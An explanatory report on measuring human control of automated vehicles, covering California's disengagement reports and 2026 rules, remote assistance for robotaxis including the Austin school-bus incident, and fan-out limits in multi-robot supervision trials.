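For more than a decade, California collected a public record of how often people took back control from automated test cars. A 2012 state law provided for their regulation, and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) wrote the first testing rules, which Autoblog (2014) summarized. Companies had to register every car and driver, put the drivers through a defensive driving course and carry $5 million in insurance. A one-year permit for 10 cars and 20 drivers cost $150.

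Companies also had to send the DMV a yearly report of their disengagements, the events in which automated driving ended and a person took over. The last set covers December 2024 to November 2025. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), which announced that set, describes a disengagement as a safety driver taking control because of a technology failure or other concern. The DMV dropped the requirement two months after that announcement. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the change describes the old rule as covering any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary and routine ones. A driver who switches to manual to park for lunch would count under the second description but hardly under the first. In practice, according to The Robot Report, each company decided for itself what a disengagement was.

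The reports covered only tests on California's public roads with cars at Level 3 or above. They left out simulation, driving on private tracks or in other states, and everything done under a deployment permit, which companies need to operate beyond testing.

### How the reports became a ranking

Each report gave the miles driven in autonomous mode and the number of disengagements. Dividing the first by the second gives miles per disengagement, which looks like a score. In the year to November 2020, Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, averaged 29,945 miles per disengagement, and Cruise, then owned by General Motors, averaged 28,520. Crowe (2021), in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*, called them the leaders among 29 companies.

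The two companies' rates differed by 5%. If disengagements occur independently, each company would need about 3,200 of them for a gap of that size to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. At roughly one disengagement every 29,000 miles, each company would have to drive more than 90 million miles. All the permit holders together logged about 9 million in the 2025 reporting year. These figures therefore can't show which company was ahead, even if both had counted disengagements the same way on the same roads.

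Companies' disengagement rates probably weren't comparable, because each company chose its own routes, and the routes can affect the rate more than the car does. Suppose a car averages one disengagement every 50,000 miles on motorways and one every 1,000 miles downtown. If it does nine tenths of its driving on motorways, it averages about 8,500 miles per disengagement. If it does nine tenths downtown, the same car with the same driver averages about 1,100. A company that tests mostly downtown would rank far lower, even though it learns more about difficult traffic.

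The safety driver's behavior also affects the disengagement rate. A driver who waits to see whether the car will manage records fewer disengagements than one who takes over at the first doubt, but takes a greater risk with other people's lives. An inattentive driver records the fewest until there is a crash. Under California's definition, the fatal drive in Tempe would have added a single disengagement to Uber's total, because the operator turned the wheel just before impact.

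Driverless cars have no safety driver, so they produce no disengagements of this kind. In the 2024 reporting year, 552,895 of the 4,498,066 test miles were driverless, according to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). As companies moved their most reliable operations to driverless testing and then to deployment, the record of safety-driver takeovers covered a shrinking share of the autonomous driving the public encountered.

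Companies therefore had good reason to question the data, and had been doing so for years when Claims Journal (2020) reported on the dispute. But the best argument for the reports, given in the same article, is that they were the only standardized measure of the technology available to the US public. They were also compulsory, and the DMV moved to suspend Pegasus Technology Holdings' permit when the company failed to file for 2023. The department never recommended the ranking and said it hadn't designed the reports for comparing companies.

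The figures are more useful for following one company over time. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, pointed out that Nuro went from 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles in 2024 to 244 in 157,561 miles in 2025, a fall from 2,044 miles per disengagement to 646. The disengagement rate roughly tripled, with a 95% interval of about 2.5 to 4 times, so chance is a poor explanation. Consumer Watchdog took the increase as a bad sign for a new venture involving Uber and Lucid. It may be one, but harder routes, a new vehicle or stricter instructions to the drivers could have the same effect. The increase is a good reason to ask Nuro what changed, and a regulator with access to its logs could find out.

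### What a million clean miles can show

Even a perfect count of dangerous interventions would leave a statistical problem, because the events that matter most are rare. Suppose they occur independently at a constant rate of *r* per mile. The chance of seeing none in *n* miles is then e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. If no event occurs in *n* miles, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/*n*, because a higher rate would have produced at least one event more than 95% of the time.

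One million miles without an event thus can't show that the rate is below about 3 per million miles, or one event every 333,000 miles. A single event raises that bound to about 4.7 per million. The US has very roughly one road death per 100 million miles driven, so showing that a car does better takes some 300 million miles without a death. At 9 million miles a year, all of California's test fleets together would need 33 years to drive that far.

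The test mileage that the DMV requires can prove little about safety by itself. Under the 2026 rules, a car manufacturer must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it applies for commercial deployment. A phase with no dangerous failures supports an upper bound on the failure rate of one per 16,700 miles. For heavy trucks, the requirement is 500,000 miles per phase, which lowers the bound to one per 167,000 miles. Most of the assurance therefore has to come from the safety case that the department also requires, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.

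The formula also holds only if the car stays the same, but developers change its software constantly. Suppose a fleet drives a million clean miles on ten successive versions, 100,000 miles on each. The bound of 3 per million still holds for the average rate over the ten versions, but for the latest version, the only one now on the road, the bound is 3 per 100,000 miles, which is ten times weaker. A company can count the earlier miles only if it has separate evidence that the updates didn't make anything worse, such as a rerun of recorded situations in simulation. Updates usually improve a system but can also introduce new faults, so discarding all the earlier miles is too strict and counting them all in full is too generous.

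Restarting the count after a failure creates a subtler error. If a company fixes the apparent cause of each dangerous event and starts again from zero, it will eventually have a long clean run, even if none of the fixes worked. If the true rate is 10 dangerous events per million miles, each attempt has a 5% chance of lasting 300,000 miles without one, so on average the twentieth attempt succeeds. The company could then announce 300,000 clean miles on its newest software and omit the nineteen failures. Readers need the whole history, with the software versions marked, to judge such a claim.

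### California's rules of 2026

The California DMV published its first draft of new rules in April 2025 and revised it twice. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the final version on 28 April 2026. The new rules eliminate disengagement reports. The department accepted the industry's argument that many disengagements happen for discretionary or routine reasons and that they have the least direct connection with safety of the available measures.

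In their place, companies that test with a safety driver must report system failures every month. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a reportable failure as a malfunction that prevents the automated system from reliably performing its part of the driving. Whenever the test driver takes over in response to one, the company must report the time, place and cause, regardless of what its simulations predict would have happened without the takeover.

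This is a disengagement report without the routine cases, and the company still decides which cases are routine. That decision is difficult when a person takes over from a car that is working as designed. In Tempe, for example, Uber's system was designed to suppress its own braking. An engineer could call that a failure, because the system couldn't drive reliably, or a design limitation, because nothing was broken. The form's list of causes includes the weather and the actions of other road users, which suggests the broader definition of failure. If companies report takeovers only when something breaks, they will leave out some of the most informative interventions.

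The new measure for driverless tests is the vehicle immobilization, in which a car stops in an active traffic lane, can't continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. Companies report monthly how many minutes passed before a person drove the car, what they tried first, and how the car finally left. They also report whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, stood on railway tracks, or was one of several of their cars stuck within 50 metres of each other. A blackout in San Francisco had made such clusters a practical concern.

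A third report covers hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. Braking counts as hard if the car slows by at least 3 m/s while decelerating at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second. The company states what kind of object triggered the braking, which can be "no recognized object". Over time, the reports could show how common false braking is, the problem that Uber and Ford both cited. The DMV narrowed the criteria after companies objected that sensible manoeuvres would be counted as faults.

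The department still requires collision reports and has aligned them with the federal ones. A test car must store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a crash, and the company must keep that data for three years. Police can now send a manufacturer a notice when its car commits a traffic violation. Companies also report their miles monthly, separately for tests with and without a driver, and must say so if a month passed without a failure or an immobilization. Anyone with the data can therefore calculate the 3/*n* bound for a company. But the monthly reports don't have to include the software version, so outsiders can't tell which miles were driven with the version now on the road.

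### The UN regulation on automated driving systems

WP.29, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe, has drawn up a global regulation for automated driving systems that relies less on counting events. Unlike Regulation 157, it applies to automated driving in general. Manufacturers must have documented processes for finding and controlling risks from design through to use on the road, known as a safety management system, and authorities audit this system. Manufacturers must also present a safety case, monitor their vehicles in service and report safety-relevant occurrences.

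California's safety case must similarly describe the company's safety management system, with examples of incidents the system detected and what the company did about them. This handles changing software better than a mileage total does, because an auditor can examine how the company checks each update before release. But an audit of a process can miss a poor result. A company may have a thorough procedure for training remote staff and never measure whether they respond in time. Reports from vehicles in service can reveal such a gap, but only after something has gone wrong.

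### Which reports measure human control

Few of California's measures say anything about whether a person could have changed what the car did.

| Measure | What it shows about human control |
|---|---|
| Disengagements (dropped) | How often a person took over, for any reason the company counted |
| System failures | How often a person took over after a malfunction |
| Immobilizations | How long a stopped car waited for a person to drive it |
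| Hard braking | Nothing; it describes the car |
| Collisions and police notices | Nothing directly; they are outcomes |
| Delay on the link to remote staff | The machine's share of the response time |
| Answering first responders within 30 seconds | Whether a person can be reached |

The report of system failures is closest to the old measure and has the same gap. It counts successful and late takeovers alike, without recording the time between the fault and the driver's response, and it includes a failure the driver never noticed only if something else reveals it. Immobilization reports include a time, but it is measured from when the car has already stopped. They show how quickly people can clear up afterwards, which matters a great deal to an ambulance crew, but they provide little information about preventing a collision.

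The rules cover remote staff in more detail than before. They distinguish a remote driver, who steers, brakes or accelerates from a distance, from a remote assistant, who gives advice or new goals to a car that continues to drive itself. Remote drivers need a permit and a clean enough driving record. The DMV also proposed permits for assistants, but withdrew the proposal after companies objected that assistants don't drive. In its safety case for driverless cars, a company must state the average and maximum delay on the link between the car and the assistant, and how it tested that its operations can cope with those delays. The delays are direct measurements of a term in the time condition, but the company supplies them with its application and no monthly report updates them. The monthly test reports also don't include how often the cars ask for help. A car that moves on after a remote assistant's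 advice may not count as immobilized, even though the form lists a command from the assistant as one way a car can leave the lane.

The new rules also require companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and, when officials close off an area, to direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. The two-minute limit applies to sending the instruction, so a company can meet it even if a car remains in the area and blocks a fire engine.

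SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, asked the DMV to collect monthly figures on how many of these calls reach a remote assistant within 30 seconds, one minute or two minutes. It specified an assistant who knows the situation and can affect the car's movement, because a quick answer from anyone else gives the caller no control. This would have been the most direct measure of human control in the set, but the monthly reports in the adopted testing rules don't include it. California will instead penalize companies when a car has been in the way for more than 30 minutes, according to Moon (2026) in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*.

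## Remote assistance for driverless taxis and the school bus in Austin

A driverless taxi has nobody on board who can drive it, so people influence it during a trip from a control centre, sometimes on another continent. Most US companies let these people advise the car (remote assistance) but not steer or brake it (remote driving). Assistants don't have to react as quickly as remote drivers and can usually take a few seconds, but their answers still have to be right. In January 2026 an assistant gave a wrong answer to a car in Austin, Texas, and the car drove past a school bus that was picking up children.

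### From the car's question to the answer

The exchange usually begins when the car's software is uncertain about something, such as an odd road closure or a police officer's hand signal. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, describe the steps that follow. The car encodes its camera and other sensor data and sends them over a wireless network. Software at the control centre decodes the data and displays them on a screen for an operator, who answers with a mouse, button or other device. The car receives the answer and converts it into a form its driving software can use.

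Seven US companies described their versions of this process to Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. His office published the letters in one document, which opens with *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), the reply from a maker of driverless truck systems. At Waymo, the system matches each request with an available agent certified for that type of task. The tasks range from checking whether the cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The agent answers, then returns to a pool to wait for a request from another car. At Motional, the car stops and sends its own plan, which the agent can approve or replace, for example with two lane changes around a blocked pick-up area.

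The car keeps driving or stays where it is while the agent considers its request. Waymo said in its letter that agents answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the car resolves most of its questions before anyone replies.

Finally, the car accepts or rejects the advice. In one example from Waymo, a car waited before taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it, and moved once the road was clear. If nobody answers or the link fails, the companies' vehicles are supposed to reach a minimal risk condition on their own. An Aurora truck, for instance, would pull off the freeway.

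### Where assistance ends and driving begins

Shi and colleagues distinguish assistance from driving by the stage at which the car's software processes the person's input. They divide the software into three stages, which sense the surroundings, plan a path, and act on the steering, brakes and motor. The person is assisting if the car processes their input only in the sensing or planning stages, and driving if the input goes to the controllers or actuators in the last stage.

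The equipment on the desk therefore doesn't determine whether a remote operator is providing assistance. Suppose a car can't distinguish whether a dark patch ahead is a shadow or an object. A person could use a steering wheel and pedals to show what they would do, and the car could use the wheel's movement as information about the patch without copying it. Shi and colleagues would call this assistance.

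By the same test, Tesla permits remote driving. The company explains in its letter that operators may take direct control once every other intervention has failed. They can do so only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits them to 10 mph. If a Waymo car has stopped in a lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. Waymo doesn't count this as remote driving and said in February 2026 that nobody had used the tool outside training. Waymo doesn't specify whether the prompt goes to the car's planner, which could reject it, or straight to the car's controls, so it is unclear whether this is remote driving under Shi and colleagues' definition.

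The speed limits matter more than the label. With a total delay of two seconds and the braking assumed in the first section, a car needs about 10 metres to stop from 10 mph but less than 2 metres from 2 mph.

Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, think that robotaxi companies chose remote assistance largely because it is easier to build, and that remote driving would often work better. Their example is a truck that travels between depots, mostly on highways. A remote driver could take over while the truck was moving and drive it through several miles without lane markings, whereas an assistant could help only after the truck had stopped. Hans works for Vay, a company that develops remote driving, but the point about stopping is sound. Stopping disturbs traffic, but it also gives the assistant time to think, and an assistant can work with a slower connection than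 a remote driver needs.

Advice can still make the car less safe. Shi and colleagues describe an assistant who tells a car that the area ahead is drivable although the car has detected an object there. The car may then ignore the object, and it may enter conditions it wasn't designed for, where it can't reliably avoid collisions. They conclude that the assistant must watch continuously in such cases.

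A broken link is most dangerous in the same situation. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) describe a car that calls for help at a construction site it can't handle alone. If the connection degrades halfway through, the person can no longer guide the car, and the car may be unable to find a safe place to stop. Braking in a straight line isn't reliably safe, because a vehicle behind may hit the car. They therefore propose allowing remote operation only where the vehicle can complete a minimal risk manoeuvre without the link.

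### The replies to Senator Markey

Senator Edward J. Markey sent each company 14 questions on 3 February 2026. The replies came between 17 February and 26 March. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by his office, compares the replies and adds some figures from later correspondence.

| Company | Where the remote staff work | One-way link delay | Can they drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | No |
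| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) | No, but can prompt a stopped car to creep at 2 mph |
| Zoox | United States | At worst 333 ms | No |

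Of the operations for which the letters give numbers, Waymo's is by far the largest. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a blog post published on the day of the company's reply, reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. About half of Waymo's agents are in the Philippines. A team based only in the US handles the more complex tasks, such as dealing with collisions and the police.

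Waymo's agents abroad need a Philippine driving licence and receive training in US road rules. The other companies require a US licence, though Motional exempts a few agents who can't get one because of a disability. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work under eight hours and take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Long shifts are probably less of a problem for people who answer questions than for people who watch a road continuously, but none of the companies offers evidence on how answers change over a shift.

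Markey's office regards the range of delays as a sign that each company has set its own safety threshold. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research or federal standard identifies a dangerous delay for remote assistance. The delays on Waymo's US and overseas links differ by a tenth of a second, in which a car at 25 mph travels just over a metre. That could matter a good deal to a remote driver, but it is minor for an assistant who needs several seconds to read and answer a question, especially if the car is stationary.

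Waymo's figures are median delays, so half of all messages take longer. The longest delays would be more informative. May Mobility's worst case is more than three times its usual delay. Waymo was also asked for its worst case but didn't give one.

### Why the missing frequency matters

None of the seven companies disclosed how often its staff intervene, which makes the ratio of vehicles to agents hard to interpret. Waymo's figures come to about 43 vehicles per agent on duty, although some of those vehicles will be charging or parked. With 70 agents on duty at all times, Waymo has 11,760 hours of agent time a week, or about 10 seconds for each of the 4 million miles its cars drive in a week.

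A figure of 43 vehicles per agent and a median delay of 150 milliseconds don't show how often the cars need help. If an answer takes 10 seconds, two companies with 70 agents each could both report these figures even if one company's cars needed an answer every mile and the other's needed one every thousand miles. Agents at the first company would have no time to spare, while those at the second would spend most of their shift waiting. The first company would depend heavily on human help, and its staff would be overwhelmed when many cars needed help at once, as in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025.

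The frequency of questions also determines how much harm a given error rate can do. Suppose one answer in a thousand is wrong and the car follows it. Waymo's fleet would receive about 40 wrong answers a week if it received one answer every 100 miles, but only one wrong answer every two or three weeks if it received one answer every 10,000 miles.

The companies gave reasons for refusing. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and argued that a raw count of requests reveals little about its driving system, because the cars resolve most of them unaided. May Mobility warned that comparisons could mislead because companies don't measure interventions in a standard way. This objection is fair, since a car set to request help whenever it is slightly uncertain will send more requests than a reckless one. The case against California's disengagement reports is similar.

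However, Markey had also asked for the share of sessions in which human input changed the car's driving plan, which would separate the requests that mattered from those that resolved themselves. A regulator could track that share and the number of requests over time within one company, without ranking it against others. Motional came closest to answering, reporting that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. This suggests that its cars have learned to get around such obstacles, but the total number of remote interactions could have risen or fallen in the meantime.

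### The companies' case and the limits of the veto

The companies mainly argue that the car never gives up the driving task. Their agents don't brake for pedestrians, so a slow agent can't cause a collision by failing to brake. In January 2026, for example, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph in Santa Monica, California, braked but struck a child, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote agent then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The agent's work began after the collision, so even the fastest link wouldn't have let them prevent it.

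The small number of agents also partly supports Waymo's claim to autonomy, because seventy people can't continuously drive or even watch 3,000 cars. Waymo says the cars make fewer requests per mile as the software improves. It also reports that over their first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers have in the same areas. This is the company's own comparison, but it covers the whole system, including any mistakes by agents. If it's correct, bad advice from agents can't have been causing serious crashes on a large scale, though it could still have caused many violations that hurt nobody.

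Markey's office objects that companies conceal how much remote help the cars get, so the public can't judge how autonomous they are. It also objects to overseas staff, citing longer delays, foreign data laws and unfamiliarity with US roads. Its most important doubt is about the cars' ability to veto remote advice. All seven companies said their vehicles would disregard dangerous advice. Zoox, for example, wrote that its robotaxi wouldn't act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk".

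Such a veto can work well when the car's sensors detect the danger directly, as with the cyclist in Waymo's example. It is much weaker when the advice concerns what the car was unsure about, because a car that could reliably recognize a wrong answer would seldom have needed to request help. Waymo says that its cars sometimes request context even when they could confidently proceed, and in those cases the car can compare the agent's answer with its own assessment. If the two disagree, what the car should do depends on which mistake would be worse.

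### East Oltorf Street, 12 January 2026

The case that raised this doubt happened in Austin at about 7:55 on a clear, dry morning. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. A school bus had stopped to pick up students in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through lanes in each direction. The bus's red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing these signals.

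An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car passed the bus in the eastbound lane next to the Waymo. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus, whose stop arms were still extended, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

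The car stopped and sent a remote agent the right question, as a cautious designer would want. The agent replied, and the link must have worked well enough to carry the reply, but the answer was wrong and the car acted on it.

The NTSB has not determined why the agent answered "No", and its account doesn't include the response time or the image the agent saw. The agent may have misread a clear image, or the image may have been poor. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection gave the agent outdated information. That seems unlikely if the delay was near Waymo's US median, because the bus still had its stop arms out when the car drove past. The office also asks whether the agent held a US licence. The agent was in Michigan, so bringing Waymo's overseas work back to the US wouldn't by itself have prevented this mistake.

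The remote assistant had little need to act quickly. The car was stationary, and waiting until the bus retracted its stop arms would have meant only a short delay for an empty vehicle. The time condition assumes that the intervention is the right one. Here, a person intervened in time but removed the protection that the car had already provided by stopping.

The incident would have counted as a success by the usual proxies, because the agent answered the request, the car didn't get stuck in a traffic lane, and nobody had to retrieve it. Scoring by response time might even have ranked a quick "No" above a slow "Yes". The school district was able to report the violation because its buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing their stop arms.

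### The recall and the investigations

The January case was one of a series. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating Waymo cars that passed school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a defect that in some circumstances made cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus drive on before the bus had switched off its signals. Waymo had updated the software of 3,067 vehicles by 17 November, eight weeks before the January case, and told NHTSA of the recall in December.

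*Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that the Austin school district had counted about two dozen violations by late January. At least four came after the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Waymo replied that its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters safely every week, and that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 such violations a year. Five other cars passed the same bus on 12 January, which supports the company's point about human drivers. But Waymo operates a tiny share of the city's vehicles, so a comparison would need the number of buses that each group encountered.

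The published accounts identify a wrong answer from an agent in only one of these violations, so they don't show how much of the problem comes from remote assistance. This matters for the remedy because an update that makes the car better at recognizing flashing lights doesn't correct an agent's mistake, unless it also changes when the car requests help or how much weight it gives the agent's answer.

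The NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026 and expected it to take 12 to 14 months, so its finding on the cause would come in early 2027. The board can recommend changes but can't enforce them. It has since added another case, in which a Waymo car passed an Austin bus on 25 March (Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*).

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. NHTSA plans to find out what caused the later violations. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a car gets a citation only if someone records the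 violation.

Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance when it wrote its report. The industry has a voluntary standard, a best practice from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium that Aurora helped to develop. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme and confirmed that its policies and practices conformed to this standard. Zoox is subject to some federal conditions, because the NHTSA exemption that lets it operate expressly permits remote guidance and requires training and reporting. California's rules of April 2026 apply more broadly.

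Germany has specific regulations for remote operation. Hans and Walter explain that its law on autonomous driving creates the role of a technical supervisor, who is responsible for the vehicle's compliance with traffic law but doesn't have to watch it all the time. This responsibility gives supervisors a reason to check their answers, but it doesn't measure how often those answers are right.

### Measuring whether the answers are right

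Several of the companies check the quality of their agents' work. Waymo's letter lists correctness and handling time as its two measures of performance. Tesla audits a random selection of help requests, and Motional tracks how many sessions end successfully and how long they take. None of the seven letters contains an error rate.

Handling time is a questionable target for questions like the one in Austin, where a wrong answer could kill a child and a short delay does little harm. Waymo says that it suspends an agent's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining. This gives agents a reason to be careful, but it may also discourage them from reporting mistakes that nobody else has noticed. Aurora promises not to retaliate against staff who report safety concerns, and when someone makes an error, it looks for faults in its tools as well as in the person's actions.

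Error rates would be fairly easy to measure. Waymo already trains its agents on recordings of real events. A company could mix such recordings, with known correct answers, into the live queue and count the mistakes. By the same 3/*n* rule that applies to clean miles, 3,000 test questions without an error would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about one answer in 1,000 is wrong. A control centre could get through that many in a few days. The tests would have to look like ordinary requests, because agents who recognize a test will take more care.

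A single overall rate could still hide the dangerous mistakes. Suppose cars send remote agents 100 queries about whether a school bus has active signals, and the signals are active in only 10 cases. An agent who always answers "No" would be right 90% of the time but would send the car past every bus that was loading children. Companies would need to report false "No" answers separately from false "Yes" answers, which only make the car wait.

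Because a wrong "No" can do more harm than a wrong "Yes", a car that has stopped for a possible school bus could accept a "Yes" from one agent but require a second, independent "No" before it moves. If each agent wrongly answered "No" one time in 100 and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong one time in 10,000. A second answer would help much less if the errors came from a poor image, because both agents would see the same image.

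## How many machines one person can oversee: swarm trials and the San Francisco blackout

Having a second agent check an answer adds to a control centre's work, so each agent can look after fewer cars. Waymo has about 43 vehicles for each agent on duty, and in military trials a single commander has directed about a hundred ground and air robots. Roboticists use the term "fan-out" for the number of machines one person can oversee effectively at once, and they have had a formula for it for more than twenty years.

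### Neglect tolerance and interaction time

Most robots do worse the longer nobody attends to them. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, give the example of a simple robot that travels in a given compass direction until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. Its neglect tolerance is how long it can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level, which here happens when it stops. Its interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working well again, including understanding what is wrong.

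Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, illustrate how these two times limit the number of robots. If three interactions fit into one robot's neglect time, the person can attend to three other robots before the first one needs help again, so the limit is four. More generally, each robot goes through a cycle that lasts its neglect time plus its interaction time, and it occupies the person only during the interaction. The person can keep up with *N* identical robots as long as *N* interactions fit into one cycle:

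*N* × interaction time ≤ neglect time + interaction time.

Dividing both sides by the interaction time gives the largest possible *N*:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Suppose a delivery robot runs for 180 seconds before it needs 20 seconds of help. The fan-out is 180/20 + 1 = 10. Each robot takes a tenth of the person's time, so ten robots leave no time for a break or for a problem that takes longer than usual. Earlier studies found that operators perform markedly worse when they are busy more than 70% of the time, which would reduce the limit to seven robots.

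The result also depends on what counts as acceptable performance. As Crandall and colleagues note, a lower standard permits a longer neglect time, so a company can increase its fan-out by tolerating longer standstills. Slowing the robot down has a similar effect, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. In both cases the person can oversee more robots, but each gets less done.

The standard usually concerns how well the robot does its task, which is a poor guide to danger because a robot can make excellent progress towards its target while heading for a person. Fan-out is informative about safety only if the neglect time ends early enough for the operator to step in before harm occurs. For a car in traffic, that neglect time may be a second or two. Remote assistance allows much higher ratios of cars to operators only because the car handles emergencies itself.

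Interaction time is hard to measure because the person spends most of it thinking, so Olsen and Goodrich suggest measuring fan-out directly. Researchers can add robots until the team's performance stops improving, or give a person more robots than they can use and count how many are working effectively at any time. Both methods can underestimate the person's capacity if the task has no room for more robots, for example because they get in each other's way.

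### Waiting and lost awareness

The basic formula assumes that the robots take turns needing help and that the person notices at once when one does. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, dropped both assumptions by adding a waiting time:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

If each delivery robot waits an average of 10 seconds while the person helps another, and 30 seconds more because the person hasn't noticed the problem, the fan-out drops from 10 to 180/60 + 1 = 4.

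Cummings and Mitchell measured these delays by having 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Nine had flown aircraft. Each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected events that required a change of plan and one with 13. Each had one of four kinds of computer support: a table of times and targets, a graphical timeline, a timeline with recommendations, or a timeline with automatic arming and firing that they had 30 seconds to veto.

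Waiting due to lost awareness averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queueing. The experimenters counted awareness as lost when a drone needed attention and the participant was doing nothing, for instance when a drone flew into a threat area and nobody redirected it. Lost awareness accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including the waiting times lowered the estimated capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the kind of support.

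Capacity still fell by 36% with automatic firing, because participants had to notice when a route or target needed changing. Those who received recommendations became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and they couldn't effectively control even the four they had. The experiment shows why an operator who doesn't look busy may not have capacity to spare. But only three people tested each kind of support, so it can't reliably rank the designs, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against applying its numbers elsewhere.

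A driverless taxi that requests help reduces this delay, since the agent doesn't have to discover the problem. But the car can request help only for problems it detects, and the request doesn't shorten the queue.

### One commander and a hundred robots

The largest field test of one person overseeing many robots was part of OFFSET, a programme on urban swarms run by the US military research agency DARPA. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes the programme's final exercise, held at an Army training site at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Small drones and wheeled robots searched a mock town for coded tags that stood for intelligence, hostile people and explosives. Some tags could disable a robot. The commander sat in a building out of sight of the swarm and directed it through a virtual reality headset.

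The commander chose tactics, such as surveying the outside of a building, rather than steering the robots, and could name the vehicles to use or let the software pick nearby ones with suitable cameras. The vehicles planned their own routes, tried to resolve blockages and flew back when their batteries ran low. The commander decided when to start each phase of a plan prepared in advance, how to respond to what the robots found, and what to do about those that remained stuck. Oregon State University, where Adams works, compares the role to that of a quarterback who picks a play and adjusts it.

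This arrangement avoids the limit in the fan-out formula, which assumes that each robot needs its own interaction. If a commander takes 30 seconds to specify a tactic for 15 vehicles, that is 2 seconds per vehicle. During the exercise, a commander issued a tactic meant for almost 60 vehicles.

The figure of 100 robots includes simulated ones. On the main days of data collection, a single commander had between 81 and 93 real vehicles and between 30 and 125 simulated ones. Real and simulated vehicles looked and behaved alike on the commander's display. In the shift with the most vehicles, 140 real and 60 simulated, two commanders worked together.

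### How the trial estimated workload

Each commander wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech. A meter on the table measured noise. Every five seconds, neural networks converted these signals into estimates of mental, physical, auditory and speech workload. The software combined these estimates with a value for visual workload into a score from 0 to 100. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as underload.

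Of the 12,181 usable scores from 12 shifts, 377, or about 3%, indicated overload, and none indicated underload. The overload was concentrated in certain periods. On 16 November, when important visitors were watching, the team launched as many vehicles as possible at once. In the first 35 minutes of that shift, 16% of scores indicated overload, compared with 5% in the rest.

The score peaked while the commander was trying to work out which vehicles near the launch area were blocked and which had returned because they had finished or been disabled. The longest overload lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds, while the commander was finding out how many vehicles were still active and how many needed new batteries. As in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, much of the difficulty was in knowing the machines' state.

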